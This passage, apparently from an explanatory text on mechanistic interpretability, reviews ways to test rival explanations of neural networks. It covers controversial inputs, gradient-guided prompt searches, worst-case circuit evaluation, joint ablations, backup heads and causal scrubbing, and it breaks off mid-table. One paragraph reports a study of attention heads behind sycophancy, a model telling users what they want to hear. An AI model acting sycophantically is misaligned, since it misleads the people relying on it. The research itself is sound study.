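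For the digit experiment, Golan and colleagues selected 20 controversial images for each of the 36 possible pairs of nine classifiers, 720 in all. They added 100 natural digits and asked 30 people to rate how likely each image was to contain each digit. A generative classifier's ratings correlated best with people's. It learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that makes the image most probable. Most of the classifiers trained only to map images to labels did significantly worse. The controversial images for two classifiers of this kind usually looked meaningless to people, which is evidence against both classifiers.

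Even the best model predicted each person's ratings less accurately than the average of other people's ratings did. On the 100 natural digits alone, the label-only classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the generative one did. The ranking therefore depended on which images the researchers used, and none of the nine models consistently responded as people did.

*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) applied controversial images to judgements of how different two faces look. Controversial faces made it easier to recover the correct model, especially when the data were very noisy.

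### When both explanations describe the same network

These experiments compare whole networks as rival models of human visual behaviour. In mechanistic interpretability, A and B are instead rival explanations of a single network's behaviour. The same score can be used, but the search has to change in several ways.

To begin with, it has to cover interventions, because the controversiality of extensionally equivalent explanations is low for every ordinary input. The researcher needs to search over a base input $b$ and a source input $s$ together, with $p_A$ and $p_B$ standing for the outputs that the explanations predict after the swap:

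$$c(b, s) = \min\{\, p_A(y_a \mid b, s),\; p_B(y_b \mid b, s) \,\}$$

Gradient ascent also fails if the explanations are logical formulas. A formula such as "site or $o_3$" predicts 0 or 1 with certainty, so the score jumps between 0 and 1 and provides no gradient to follow. The researcher can instead sample pairs or replace the formula with a smooth approximation. Circuits are easier to handle because running the network with everything outside the circuit ablated produces ordinary output probabilities, which have gradients. Two rival circuits can therefore serve directly as A and B.

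Finally, running a small network takes a fraction of a second, so a program can compare an explanation with the network at every step of the search. It can look directly for inputs where the explanation is wrong, without needing a second explanation. Golan and colleagues collected human responses only after their search had finished, because consulting people at every step would have been far too slow.

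### Searching through text

Gradient ascent relies on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Words can't be adjusted gradually, so searches over text have to replace whole words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads).

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, did this with eight-word sentences. Their search starts with a natural sentence $n$ and two language models. It looks for a sentence $s$ that one model finds less likely, while the other finds it at least as likely as the original:

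$$\text{minimise } \log p(s \mid m_{\text{reject}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p(s \mid m_{\text{accept}}) \geq \log p(n \mid m_{\text{accept}})$$

The program picks one of the eight positions, looks for the word that lowers the first probability most without breaking the constraint, and moves to another position. It stops after eight failed attempts in a row. One search started from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" and arrived at "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". GPT-2 assigned the new sentence a much lower probability than the original, but ELECTRA did not.

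In one study, 100 people chose which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter, and nine language models were compared on how well they predicted those choices. The models did not differ significantly on randomly paired natural sentences. They showed many differences on pairs selected from a large collection of natural sentences because two models disagreed about them. Synthetic pairs separated the models further, and the three weakest did worse than chance. GPT-2 performed best.

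Changing one word at a time explores only sentences close to the starting one. Success varied a lot with the starting sentence, so Golan and colleagues ran 100 searches for each pair of models and kept ten. The altered sentences were also often odd. People systematically preferred the original, even when one of the better models rated the altered version at least as likely.

Searches for text that activates a particular part of a language model face similar difficulties. One common method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, treats the choice of token at each position as if it could vary continuously, so that it can estimate roughly how much each replacement would change the score. It then samples some promising replacements, runs the model on each one, and keeps the best. Running the model matters because an estimate based on a tiny change can be badly wrong about a complete swap.

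Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found that the starting prompt strongly affected whether this method succeeded, and that parallel searches often finished with very different scores. Their method first grows several separate groups of prompts by adding likely tokens, then improves them with both gradient-guided and language-model-guided replacements. Keeping the groups separate prevents one early success from displacing all the other prompts. On Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT consistently found stronger activations than three earlier methods, in runs of roughly 80 seconds.

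A prompt that maximises activation may be gibberish. As *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) points out, fluent text occupies a tiny part of the space of possible prompts, and a search for activation alone has no reason to stay there. The remedy is to subtract a penalty:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$, $H(t)$ measures how unlikely the prompt is per token under a language model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method keeps a population of prompts with different values of $\lambda$, so it returns a range from fluent prompts with modest activation to strange ones with high activation.

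Replacing $f$ with a controversiality score would turn this into a search for readable inputs that separate rival explanations. Cardoso and colleagues give an example where such a search would help. A concept may appear mostly in one language in a collection of texts, so those texts can't show whether a direction in the model's activations tracks the concept or the language. A search can construct the missing combinations of concept and language.

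### Looking for the worst cases in a large sample

A simpler approach is to draw a very large sample and look at its worst cases. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three circuits that other researchers had published in 2022 and 2023:

- The indirect-object circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the other person's name, "Tiffany".
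- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts which parameter of a Python function comes next in the function's written description.
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94.

Earlier evaluations had mostly tested whether a circuit matched the full model on average. The researchers instead tested how badly it could fail. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 "corrupted" inputs, making a million pairs. They ran the circuit on the ordinary input and applied resampling ablation to everything outside it, using activations from the corrupted input. If the circuit fully accounts for the model's behavior on the task, the result should match the full model's output.

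To compare the two outputs, they used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $M(w)$ is the probability that the full model gives to the next token $w$, and $C(w)$ is the probability from the circuit, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_w M(w) \log \frac{M(w)}{C(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows when the circuit gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the model. If the model gives one token a probability of 1 and the divergence uses natural logarithms, a value of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of about 1 in 170, and a value of 14.64 means about 1 in 2.3 million.

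Those two numbers are the mean and the maximum for the indirect-object circuit. The original evaluations had used a narrower range of corrupted inputs, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso repeated the test with matched pairs. In the indirect-object task, for example, the corrupted sentence had the same place and object as the ordinary one.

| Circuit | Any pair: mean | Any pair: maximum | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: maximum |
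| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Matching the pairs removes most of the average divergence but leaves serious failures in two of the circuits. A researcher who saw only the mean of 0.59 might conclude that the indirect-object circuit was nearly complete.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the unrestricted pairs by pointing to the published explanation of the indirect-object circuit. According to that explanation, the model finds the right name without using the place or the object, so changing them outside the circuit should do no harm. This is a fair test of the claim that nothing outside the circuit matters. It's less clear that it tests the account of how the model chooses between names. In the worst pair, the full model's top answer was "Tiffany"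 and the circuit's was "them". The corrupted sentence mentioned three people, Samuel, Adam and Daniel, which makes "them" a natural ending. The failure may therefore involve the choice between a name and a pronoun, which the explanation doesn't cover. The matched pairs provide more direct evidence against it. Among the worst of these, the circuit often repeated the giver's name, as in "Jacob gave a necklace to Jacob".

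The worst cases also suggested where to look for missing parts. The indirect-object circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers speculate that romantic contexts engage components outside the circuit. The ten worst cases are weak evidence for this on their own, since four involve basketballs and the four with a kiss all use the same sentence about Erica and Justin. Breaking down the whole sample by object gives better support, although the circuit also did badly with some other objects and places. Nobody has yet identified any such components.

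Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared one corrupted input, a function with a parameter named "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the word did not appear in the ordinary input. The researchers found no pattern that held across the full sample of docstring pairs.

The greater-than circuit was more robust. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer matched the model's. Most of these cases combined a late year, such as 1694, with a corrupted year ending in 01. Very few endings are possible after 94 and nearly all are possible after 01, so some divergence is understandable.

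Sampling needs no gradients and keeps every input within the task. But it can find only failures that the templates allow, and the indirect-object sentences had just eight possible objects. It also finds only the worst pair in the sample, which may not be the worst pair possible. To use the method on two rival circuits, a researcher could rank the pairs by the divergence between the circuits and then check which circuit's output is closer to the full model's on the top-ranked pairs.

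### Asking a language model to write counterexamples

Some explanations use concepts that are hard to turn into a score. "This part of the model represents reasoning" is an example, because no formula reliably identifies text that contains reasoning. But a language model can write both text that contains reasoning and text that only looks like it does.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) applies this approach to features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Other researchers had labelled some features "reasoning features" because they were much more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions also contain many expressions such as "wait" and "let's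 break this down", so a feature that detects one of these expressions would show the same difference.

| Text | "Reasoning" predicts | "Surface cue" predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning with the cue | Active | Active |
| Ordinary text without the cue | Inactive | Inactive |
| Ordinary text with the cue | Inactive | Active |
| Reasoning without the cue | Active | Inactive |

The usual comparison includes only the first two rows, where the explanations agree. The bottom two rows are separating tests.

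A theoretical argument makes the surface-cue explanation plausible. Training a sparse autoencoder penalises activity. In a simplified model, this penalty shrinks every component of a signal by a fixed amount and sets small components to zero. Suppose a cue has strength 1 along one direction, while the rest of the reasoning also has total strength 1 but is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the penalty removes 0.3 from each component, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7 and almost everything else disappears. Real training is more complicated, so Ma and colleagues present their version of this argument as motivation for the experiments.

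#### Inserting the cue

They selected the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text in each of 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages of 64 tokens. They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average activations with and without the insertion, divided by their pooled standard deviation. If the difference was statistically significant, they called the feature "token-driven" when $d$ was at least 0.8, "partially" token-driven when it was at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and "weakly" token-driven when it was at least 0.2 but below 0.5.

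Between 45% and 90% of the features fell into one of these three groups, but this includes features with weak effects. Counting only features with $d$ of at least 0.8 gives 23% to 66%. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by the most effective of several insertion methods, which makes finding an effect more likely. In two older Gemma-2 models, only 1% to 8% of features had large effects.

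In one combination, inserting a few words raised average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text, which reproduced most of the difference that the features' label was based on. A rise in activation doesn't rule out that a feature also responds to reasoning.

#### Writing the missing cases

Features that didn't respond to inserted tokens might still respond to something subtler, such as a formal tone. Ma and colleagues analysed up to 20 of these per combination, 248 in total. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, the tokens and passages that activated each feature most. Gemini proposed what the feature might be detecting, then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

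- For a false positive, it wrote text that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning. This counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
- For a false negative, it reworded a reasoning passage while trying to preserve the content. This counted if activation fell below a tenth of the false-positive threshold, or 5% of the maximum.

The process ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had at least three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then judged each feature using all the results. None of the 248 features passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to formal academic phrasing. In three other models, 117 features also failed.

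Each counterexample is fairly convincing, because the thresholds require a false positive to produce at least ten times as much activation as a false negative. But the standard for passing is severe, since a few counterexamples can disqualify a feature that tracks reasoning in most ordinary text. To interpret a pass rate of zero, it would help to know how often features that do represent their supposed concept pass the same test.

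The outcome also depended heavily on Gemini, which proposed the rival explanation, wrote the tests and judged the results. It couldn't change the activations, which came from the model under study, but its "ordinary" text may have contained reasoning, and its rewordings may have removed the reasoning they were meant to keep. Human readers who didn't know the activations could check for both errors.

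Such checks seem worthwhile given the findings of *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Stronger language models usually proposed explanations with some basis in the evidence. They went wrong more often when testing those explanations, because their plans were incomplete or their code had errors. The paper recommends keeping failed and unfinished experiments visible to human reviewers.

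Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers would select by comparing reasoning with ordinary text. Their counterexamples don't rule out that a feature responds to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that a model spreads its representation of reasoning over many features. But they do show that the standard comparison can't justify the label "reasoning feature".

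### Whether unusual inputs count

All these searches tend to find inputs that nobody would normally give the network. A defender of an explanation can object that it was meant to cover only ordinary inputs, so a failure on coloured noise or gibberish doesn't count against it.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence for this objection in *Don't trust your eyes*. Researchers use feature visualisation to work out what a unit detects, by generating an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. The team showed how misleading these images can be by adding a six-unit circuit to an image classifier, with one unit trained to tell natural images from generated ones. The circuit's output unit responded to feathers in natural images, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer reduced the classifier's accuracy only from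 69.1% to 68.7%.

That network was rigged, so they also tested an unmodified one, Inception-V1. They generated an image for each class, such as "cat", and measured how similar its activations were to those of natural images in the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two natural images of the same class and 0 is that between natural images of different classes. The generated images scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their similarity increased only in the last third.

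Natural examples may also be more informative to people. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants had to predict which of two natural images would activate a unit more. Natural examples helped them more than generated images did.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use feature visualisation to explore, not to confirm an explanation. They also prove that one can infer almost nothing about a function's other values from where it reaches its maximum and minimum, unless one already knows a lot about the function. This proof limits attempts to infer a unit's general behaviour from a visualisation of its extremes, but it doesn't apply to separating tests, which need only one input on which two explanations make different predictions. The Inception-V1 result is more of a problem for these tests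 because it suggests that a network can process a generated input by a different route. The test may then show which explanation is right about a route that ordinary inputs never take.

The main reply, which Golan and colleagues make in their study of digits, is that ordinary inputs alone can't separate rival models. A flexible model trained on natural images can match people's answers on similar images while working quite differently. In their later work on language, a simple table of how often pairs of words occur together predicted people's judgements about random natural sentences quite well, and its weaknesses became obvious only on controversial ones. Similarly, if two explanations of a network agree on every ordinary input and every swap between ordinary inputs, any test that separates them must be unusual.

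The rigged classifier illustrates both positions. "This unit detects feathers" is correct for natural images, and the doughnut is a poor guide to what the unit does in practice. But the doughnut pathway exists, so an explanation of how the unit works is incomplete without it, and an auditor looking for hidden behaviour would want to find it.

Whether an unusual input counts against an explanation depends on what the explanation claims to cover. Gibberish can't refute an explanation that covers only natural English sentences, but it can refute one that covers the network's behaviour in general, or one that someone wants to use to predict what happens under attack. The proponent needs to specify the range of inputs before the search begins, since otherwise they could exclude any input that breaks the explanation afterwards.

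A search can then stay within that range by selecting from real text, starting from natural inputs, penalising unlikely wording or keeping to a template. The studies above suggest that this often preserves the result. The generative digit classifier kept its advantage when the searches began with real digits instead of noise. Controversial sentences taken from real text separated many of the language models, and the indirect-object circuit still failed badly on matched pairs. But the reversal on natural digits shows that the result doesn't always hold.

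When the only separating inputs are strange, the researcher can use the comparison that Geirhos and colleagues applied to Inception-V1 to measure whether these inputs produce activations similar to those of ordinary inputs in the parts of the network that the explanations describe. High similarity makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that the test concerns the mechanism in dispute. If similarity is low, an explanation's failure on a strange input may reflect some other part of the network's behaviour, and either explanation could still be right or wrong about ordinary inputs. Interventions need a similar check because they can push activations outside their normal range.

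## Intervening on several parts at once

Most of the tests so far change the input or replace activations at a single site. They can miss a difference between two explanations when a part of the network has a backup, because removing only the part or only its backup leaves the output unchanged. A joint intervention can remove both in the same run.

### When single removals find nothing

Suppose a network outputs 1. Under explanation A, components $a$ and $a'$ each suffice for this output. Under explanation B, a third component $c$ produces it, and $a$ and $a'$ contribute nothing. Removing either $a$ or $a'$ alone leaves the output at 1 under both explanations, but removing both gives 0 under A and 1 under B.

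Removing $c$ would also separate them, but only if B's proponent has said where $c$ is and $c$ has no backup. Suppose that under B, $c$ and another component $c'$ each suffice. Then no single removal changes the output under either explanation. Of the six pairs, only $\{a, a'\}$ and $\{c, c'\}$ separate A from B, because removing any of the other four leaves one working part under each explanation. With three interchangeable parts under each explanation, no pair would separate A from B, and the experimenter would have to remove triples.

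### AND, OR and additive combinations

Redundancy is one of several ways in which parts can combine. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a toy network in which two attention heads feed one unit. (Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information between word positions.) Changing how the unit combines its inputs gives three versions:

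| Combination | Nothing removed | First head removed | Second head removed | Both removed | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction in the last column is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. If $\Delta(K)$ is the drop in output after removing the set $K$, then

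$$I(A_1, A_2) = \Delta(\{A_1, A_2\}) - \Delta(\{A_1\}) - \Delta(\{A_2\})$$

From single removals alone, the OR heads look exactly like two heads that do nothing.

The choice of measure can also change how parts appear to combine. Suppose the additive network counts as correct whenever its output is above 0.5. It then stays correct after either single removal and fails after the joint one, just like the OR network. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that have to choose between what an image shows and their prior knowledge. It reports that, of the answers that flipped when a whole group of heads was removed, 85.5% in Qwen-VL 7B and 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B could not be flipped by removing any single head. But single removals did reduce the margin in favour of the original answer, so many of these heads may contribute additively rather than stand in for one another.

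#### Removing and restoring

An experimenter can also start with both heads switched off and restore one. Restoring either head brings the output back to 1 in the OR network but does not change the output in the AND network. Chen and colleagues use this contrast to classify the connections, or edges, in a circuit. They search once by removing normal activations and once by restoring them to a run on an altered input. Edges that only the removal search finds count as AND, edges that only the restoration search finds count as OR, and edges that both find count as additive.

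This rule doesn't cover every combination. If three heads carry the same bit and the output follows the majority, removing one head doesn't change the output, and neither does restoring one when all three are off. An experimenter has to change two heads together to see any effect.

Chen and colleagues applied their rule to GPT-2 small on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks and on a grammatical agreement task, in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves". They used three existing search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. To check the labels on the indirect-object task, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component, repeating this 30 times per component:

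- For AND edges, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one.
- For additive edges, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.
- For OR edges, removing one had little effect. This is weak support for the label, since an edge counts as OR only if the removal search has left it out.

They also repeated each search with 30 random seeds. For the indirect-object task, circuits of 1,000 edges varied more between seeds with removal alone than with removal and restoration combined. The average number of edges on which two circuits differed was higher by 21.8 for a greedy search, 4.7 for a gradient-based search and 89.6 for a search that learns which edges to keep. This is expected if removal alone keeps an arbitrary member of each redundant group, but scoring every edge twice might also make a search more stable.

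These results don't show how common redundancy is in GPT-2. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive edges, while the other two found far fewer OR edges. The labels also depend on giving the removal and restoration circuits the same number of edges. If one circuit is much larger, additive edges get the wrong label.

### The completeness test

Using joint removals to test a whole circuit goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). That paper presented the indirect-object circuit, for which later researchers sought worst-case inputs. The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from that name, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

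Wang and colleagues measured performance by logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. The full model averaged 3.56. With the heads outside the circuit held at average values, the result was within 0.46 of this.

They recognised that a circuit can match the full model and still be missing a spare, as a circuit with only one head of the OR network would. Removing that head from both the circuit and the full model exposes the omission, because the circuit stops working while the model carries on through the other head. So they proposed removing the same set $K$ from the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and comparing the average logit differences $F$:

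$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A complete circuit should have a small score for every $K$. A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, subsets, so Wang and colleagues searched for bad cases in three ways. They drew sets at random, removed whole classes of heads with the same role, and built sets greedily. The greedy search started with an empty $K$. At each step, it drew a few of the remaining heads at random and added the best candidate, with the aim of making the incompleteness as large as possible. (The pseudocode in the appendix ranks candidates by how much they change the circuit's own performance, which isn't quite the same.)

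For comparison, they ran the same tests on a smaller circuit of 13 heads:

| Sets removed | 13-head circuit | 26-head circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.46 |
| Random sets | Clearly incomplete | Small gaps |
| Whole classes | Clearly incomplete | Small gaps |
| Greedy sets | Similarly large gaps to the larger circuit | Gaps of up to 3.09 |

The smaller circuit looks better when nothing is removed, but removing random sets or whole classes of components reverses the ranking. If Wang and colleagues had stopped there, they would have had good reason to believe the larger circuit was complete. But their greedy search found a set of components whose removal left a gap between that circuit and the full model equal to 87% of the model's original logit difference.

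The sets it found were hard to interpret. One contained two name movers, two heads that detect repetition and one head that carries information about the previous word. The sets show that something is missing but don't identify it. Wang and colleagues left them for future work.

Chen and colleagues, like several other groups, remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how far performance falls. This test takes less compute because it avoids the search over $K$, but it tries only one set, so it could miss the kind of failure that the greedy search found.

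### Backup heads

The smaller circuit failed partly because it left out what Wang and colleagues called backup name movers. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then selected eight heads whose direct effect on the output had become important. Only four behaved much like name movers. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

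Later work confirms this compensation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 on their prompts, while the eight backups roughly tripled their direct contribution. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The eight backup heads don't all compensate for the name movers. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured each head's effect with and without the name movers, replacing activations with those from a prompt containing three unrelated names. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had about the same effect either way, so they didn't compensate in this test. By contrast, the effect of head 2 in layer 10 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were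 removed. Another backup hurt performance by 0.36 in the intact model but helped by 0.24 without the name movers.

The same study found that removing the 26 heads of the circuit reduced the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is removed. Researchers therefore can't assume that removing a set of heads has at least as large an effect as removing only some of them.

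#### Spare part or counterweight?

Compensation has two rival explanations. A backup might be idle until the main component fails and then switch on. Or it might always oppose the main component in proportion to that component's signal, so that removing the signal also removes the opposition. Removing the main component completely doesn't distinguish them, because both predict that other parts will make up some of the loss.

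Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, separated them by reducing the signal gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They set these neurons to a range of values, from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to their value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). At each setting, they also intervened on a later component $r$ to measure its contribution:

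$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes at the neutral midpoint, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly its contribution depends on the main signal. A negative $\gamma_r$ means $r$ contributes more as the signal weakens. If $r$ is a backup that switches on, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise as the signal weakens, while a counterweight's would rise in a straight line.

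Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed a line, all with negative slopes.

This is fairly strong evidence against a sharp switch in those components. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a gentle curve could also fit the intermediate settings, and that their main experiments cover only one kind of question. In the models with two main neurons, slightly weakening both moved the later components by more than the sum of the effects of weakening each one alone, so even this simple picture includes interactions.

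Other behaviours show less or varying compensation. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) removed the ten most important heads for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum of the single effects for one form of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things and repeated the search on what remained. It found no strong, compact backup in any of four models, although the search could have missed a backup spread over many edges.

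### Copying from several source inputs

Experimenters can remove parts to see whether they matter, and can test what information the parts carry by making several interchange interventions in the same run. Geiger and colleagues define these interventions so that each high-level variable can take its value from a different source input.

Suppose a network adds four numbers, and two sites, P and Q, hold partial sums. Under explanation A, P holds the first number plus the second, and Q holds the third plus the fourth. Under explanation B, P holds the first plus the third, and Q holds the second plus the fourth. If we run the network on any base input but replace P with its value on [5, 6, 0, 2] and Q with its value on [3, 1, 7, 8], the output should be 11 + 15 = 26 under A and 5 + 9 = 14 under B.

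If P and Q both come from the same source, [5, 6, 0, 2], the test can't separate the explanations, because both predict 13, the ordinary total for that source. In this example, swapping P alone would also separate A from B, but the joint swap also checks for missing parts. Under both explanations, the base input should no longer affect the output after the joint swap. If changing the base still changes the output, information about the base must be reaching the output by another route.

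The sites must not overlap, since two sources can't both set the same activation. Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, handles this by giving each variable its own set of directions, but the researcher has to choose how many directions each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this too, using masks that control how much each source contributes. (Causal scrubbing takes the idea further by making many swaps at once throughout a network.)

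### How quickly the tests multiply

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but its 144 attention heads already allow far more joint removals than anyone could run:

| Heads removed together | Number of sets |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 |
| 11 | About 9 × 10¹⁵ |

The name movers and their documented backups total eleven heads. Each set must also be tested on many prompts. Testing every triple of the model's heads on 1,000 prompts would take about 487 million runs, which is feasible for a small model but requires a lot of compute for a large one. With interchange interventions, every additional source input multiplies the number of combinations by the number of possible inputs.

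Testing only pairs would not be enough. Gong and colleagues, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues, show that the effect of removing a set $K$ is the sum of an interaction term for every non-empty subset of it:

$$\Delta(K) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq K} I(T)$$

For a single component, $I(T)$ is the effect of removing it. If any one of three components is enough to produce the output, all the single and pair terms are 0, and the triple term equals the whole effect of removing all three. Even perfect measurements of every pair would not reveal this effect.

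### Shortcuts and what they miss

Greedy searches avoid testing every combination of edges by making one decision at a time. A common version removes an edge and restores it only if the output changes. When two edges feed an OR gate, the search discards whichever it tries first and keeps the other, which has become essential. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two routes, and which one depends on the search order.

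Searches that build a set by adding parts have the opposite difficulty, because they can miss perfect backups, where removing either part alone has no effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone and added them in that order until the joint effect passed a threshold. This produced 50 sets of two or more heads in which no single removal was enough to pass the threshold. But two heads that fully covered for each other would have ranked near the bottom. The greedy completeness search has a similar weakness, so the largest gap it finds is only a lower bound on the largest that exists.

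Gradient-based methods are faster still. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge from two runs of the network and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each activation. The method then multiplies that sensitivity by the planned change in the activation. In Chen and colleagues' OR network, the output is already at its maximum with both heads on, so a small change to either head has no effect and both get a score of zero.

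A refinement called EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over a series of steps from the altered input to the normal one. If both heads rise from 0 to 1 together, the OR output changes during the first half of the steps and the AND output during the second half, so each head scores 0.5 in both networks. The method now finds the redundant heads, but its scores can't distinguish OR from AND.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improve on EAP-IG by weighting each step by how far the activation moves. They prove that their scores rank components correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, where there are no interactions to miss. In the OR and AND networks, where the activations move in equal steps, their method gives the same scores of 0.5.

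A more targeted shortcut is to remove a known part of the circuit and then test every other component individually. Gong and colleagues rank each component by how much its effect grows after the removal. They prove that some backups cannot be distinguished from irrelevant components using only each component's activation, sensitivity and single-removal effect in the intact model. The growth in effect captures every interaction between a component and the removed part, and measuring it takes only two tests per component.

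With the three name movers removed, this method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed. The top of the ranking still mixed backups with other heads. But when Gong and colleagues prevented the top eight heads from compensating, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Adding those top eight to a circuit that lacked the backups reduced its incompleteness for this one removal from 0.47 to 0.24.

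Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The ranking agreed with a direct measure of compensation in 11 of 12 further cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires knowing which part to remove first. If two backups can each replace that part, neither looks important when tested individually after the removal. The researcher has to remove one backup to detect the other.

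The network's weights may help researchers choose which combinations to try. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which a main neuron writes its signal with the directions from which later components read. The closer the match, the more strongly the later component tended to respond, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the 81 components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used weights alone to group heads that appear to communicate, then removed progressively larger sets of heads from one group. The effects were not additive, which suggests redundancy inside the group. A researcher could start by removing heads together within such groups, though a backup that works through an indirect route might not be in the same group.

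## Causal scrubbing and its adversarial version

There are too many joint interventions to run them all. One way to choose among them is to use the explanation being tested. Any explanation implies that many activation swaps are harmless, either because the two activations carry the same information or because nothing relevant depends on them. In causal scrubbing, the experimenter makes all of these swaps in the same run and checks whether the network still performs well. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

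### A scrubbed run, step by step

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of a graph $G$ of the network's computation, a graph $I$ of the high-level model, and a correspondence $c$ that matches each node of $I$ to a node of $G$. If one node feeds another in $I$, the matching nodes in $G$ must have the same connection. The correspondence is an alignment that specifies which nodes match, but not how the activations represent a value such as "true".

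In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a network reads three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Components A, B and C each read all three, and D combines their outputs into an answer. The hypothesis has three nodes:

- A carries whether $z_1$ is above 3.
- B carries whether $z_2$ is above 3.
- D carries whether at least one of these is true.

According to the hypothesis, C and $z_3$ don't matter. Each input is labeled true or false, and the loss measures how badly D's output fits the label.

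The experimenter starts at the output and works backwards, picking a new input for each node. Here is how one run might go:

| What the experimenter picks | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference input | None | (5, 6, 7), labelled true |
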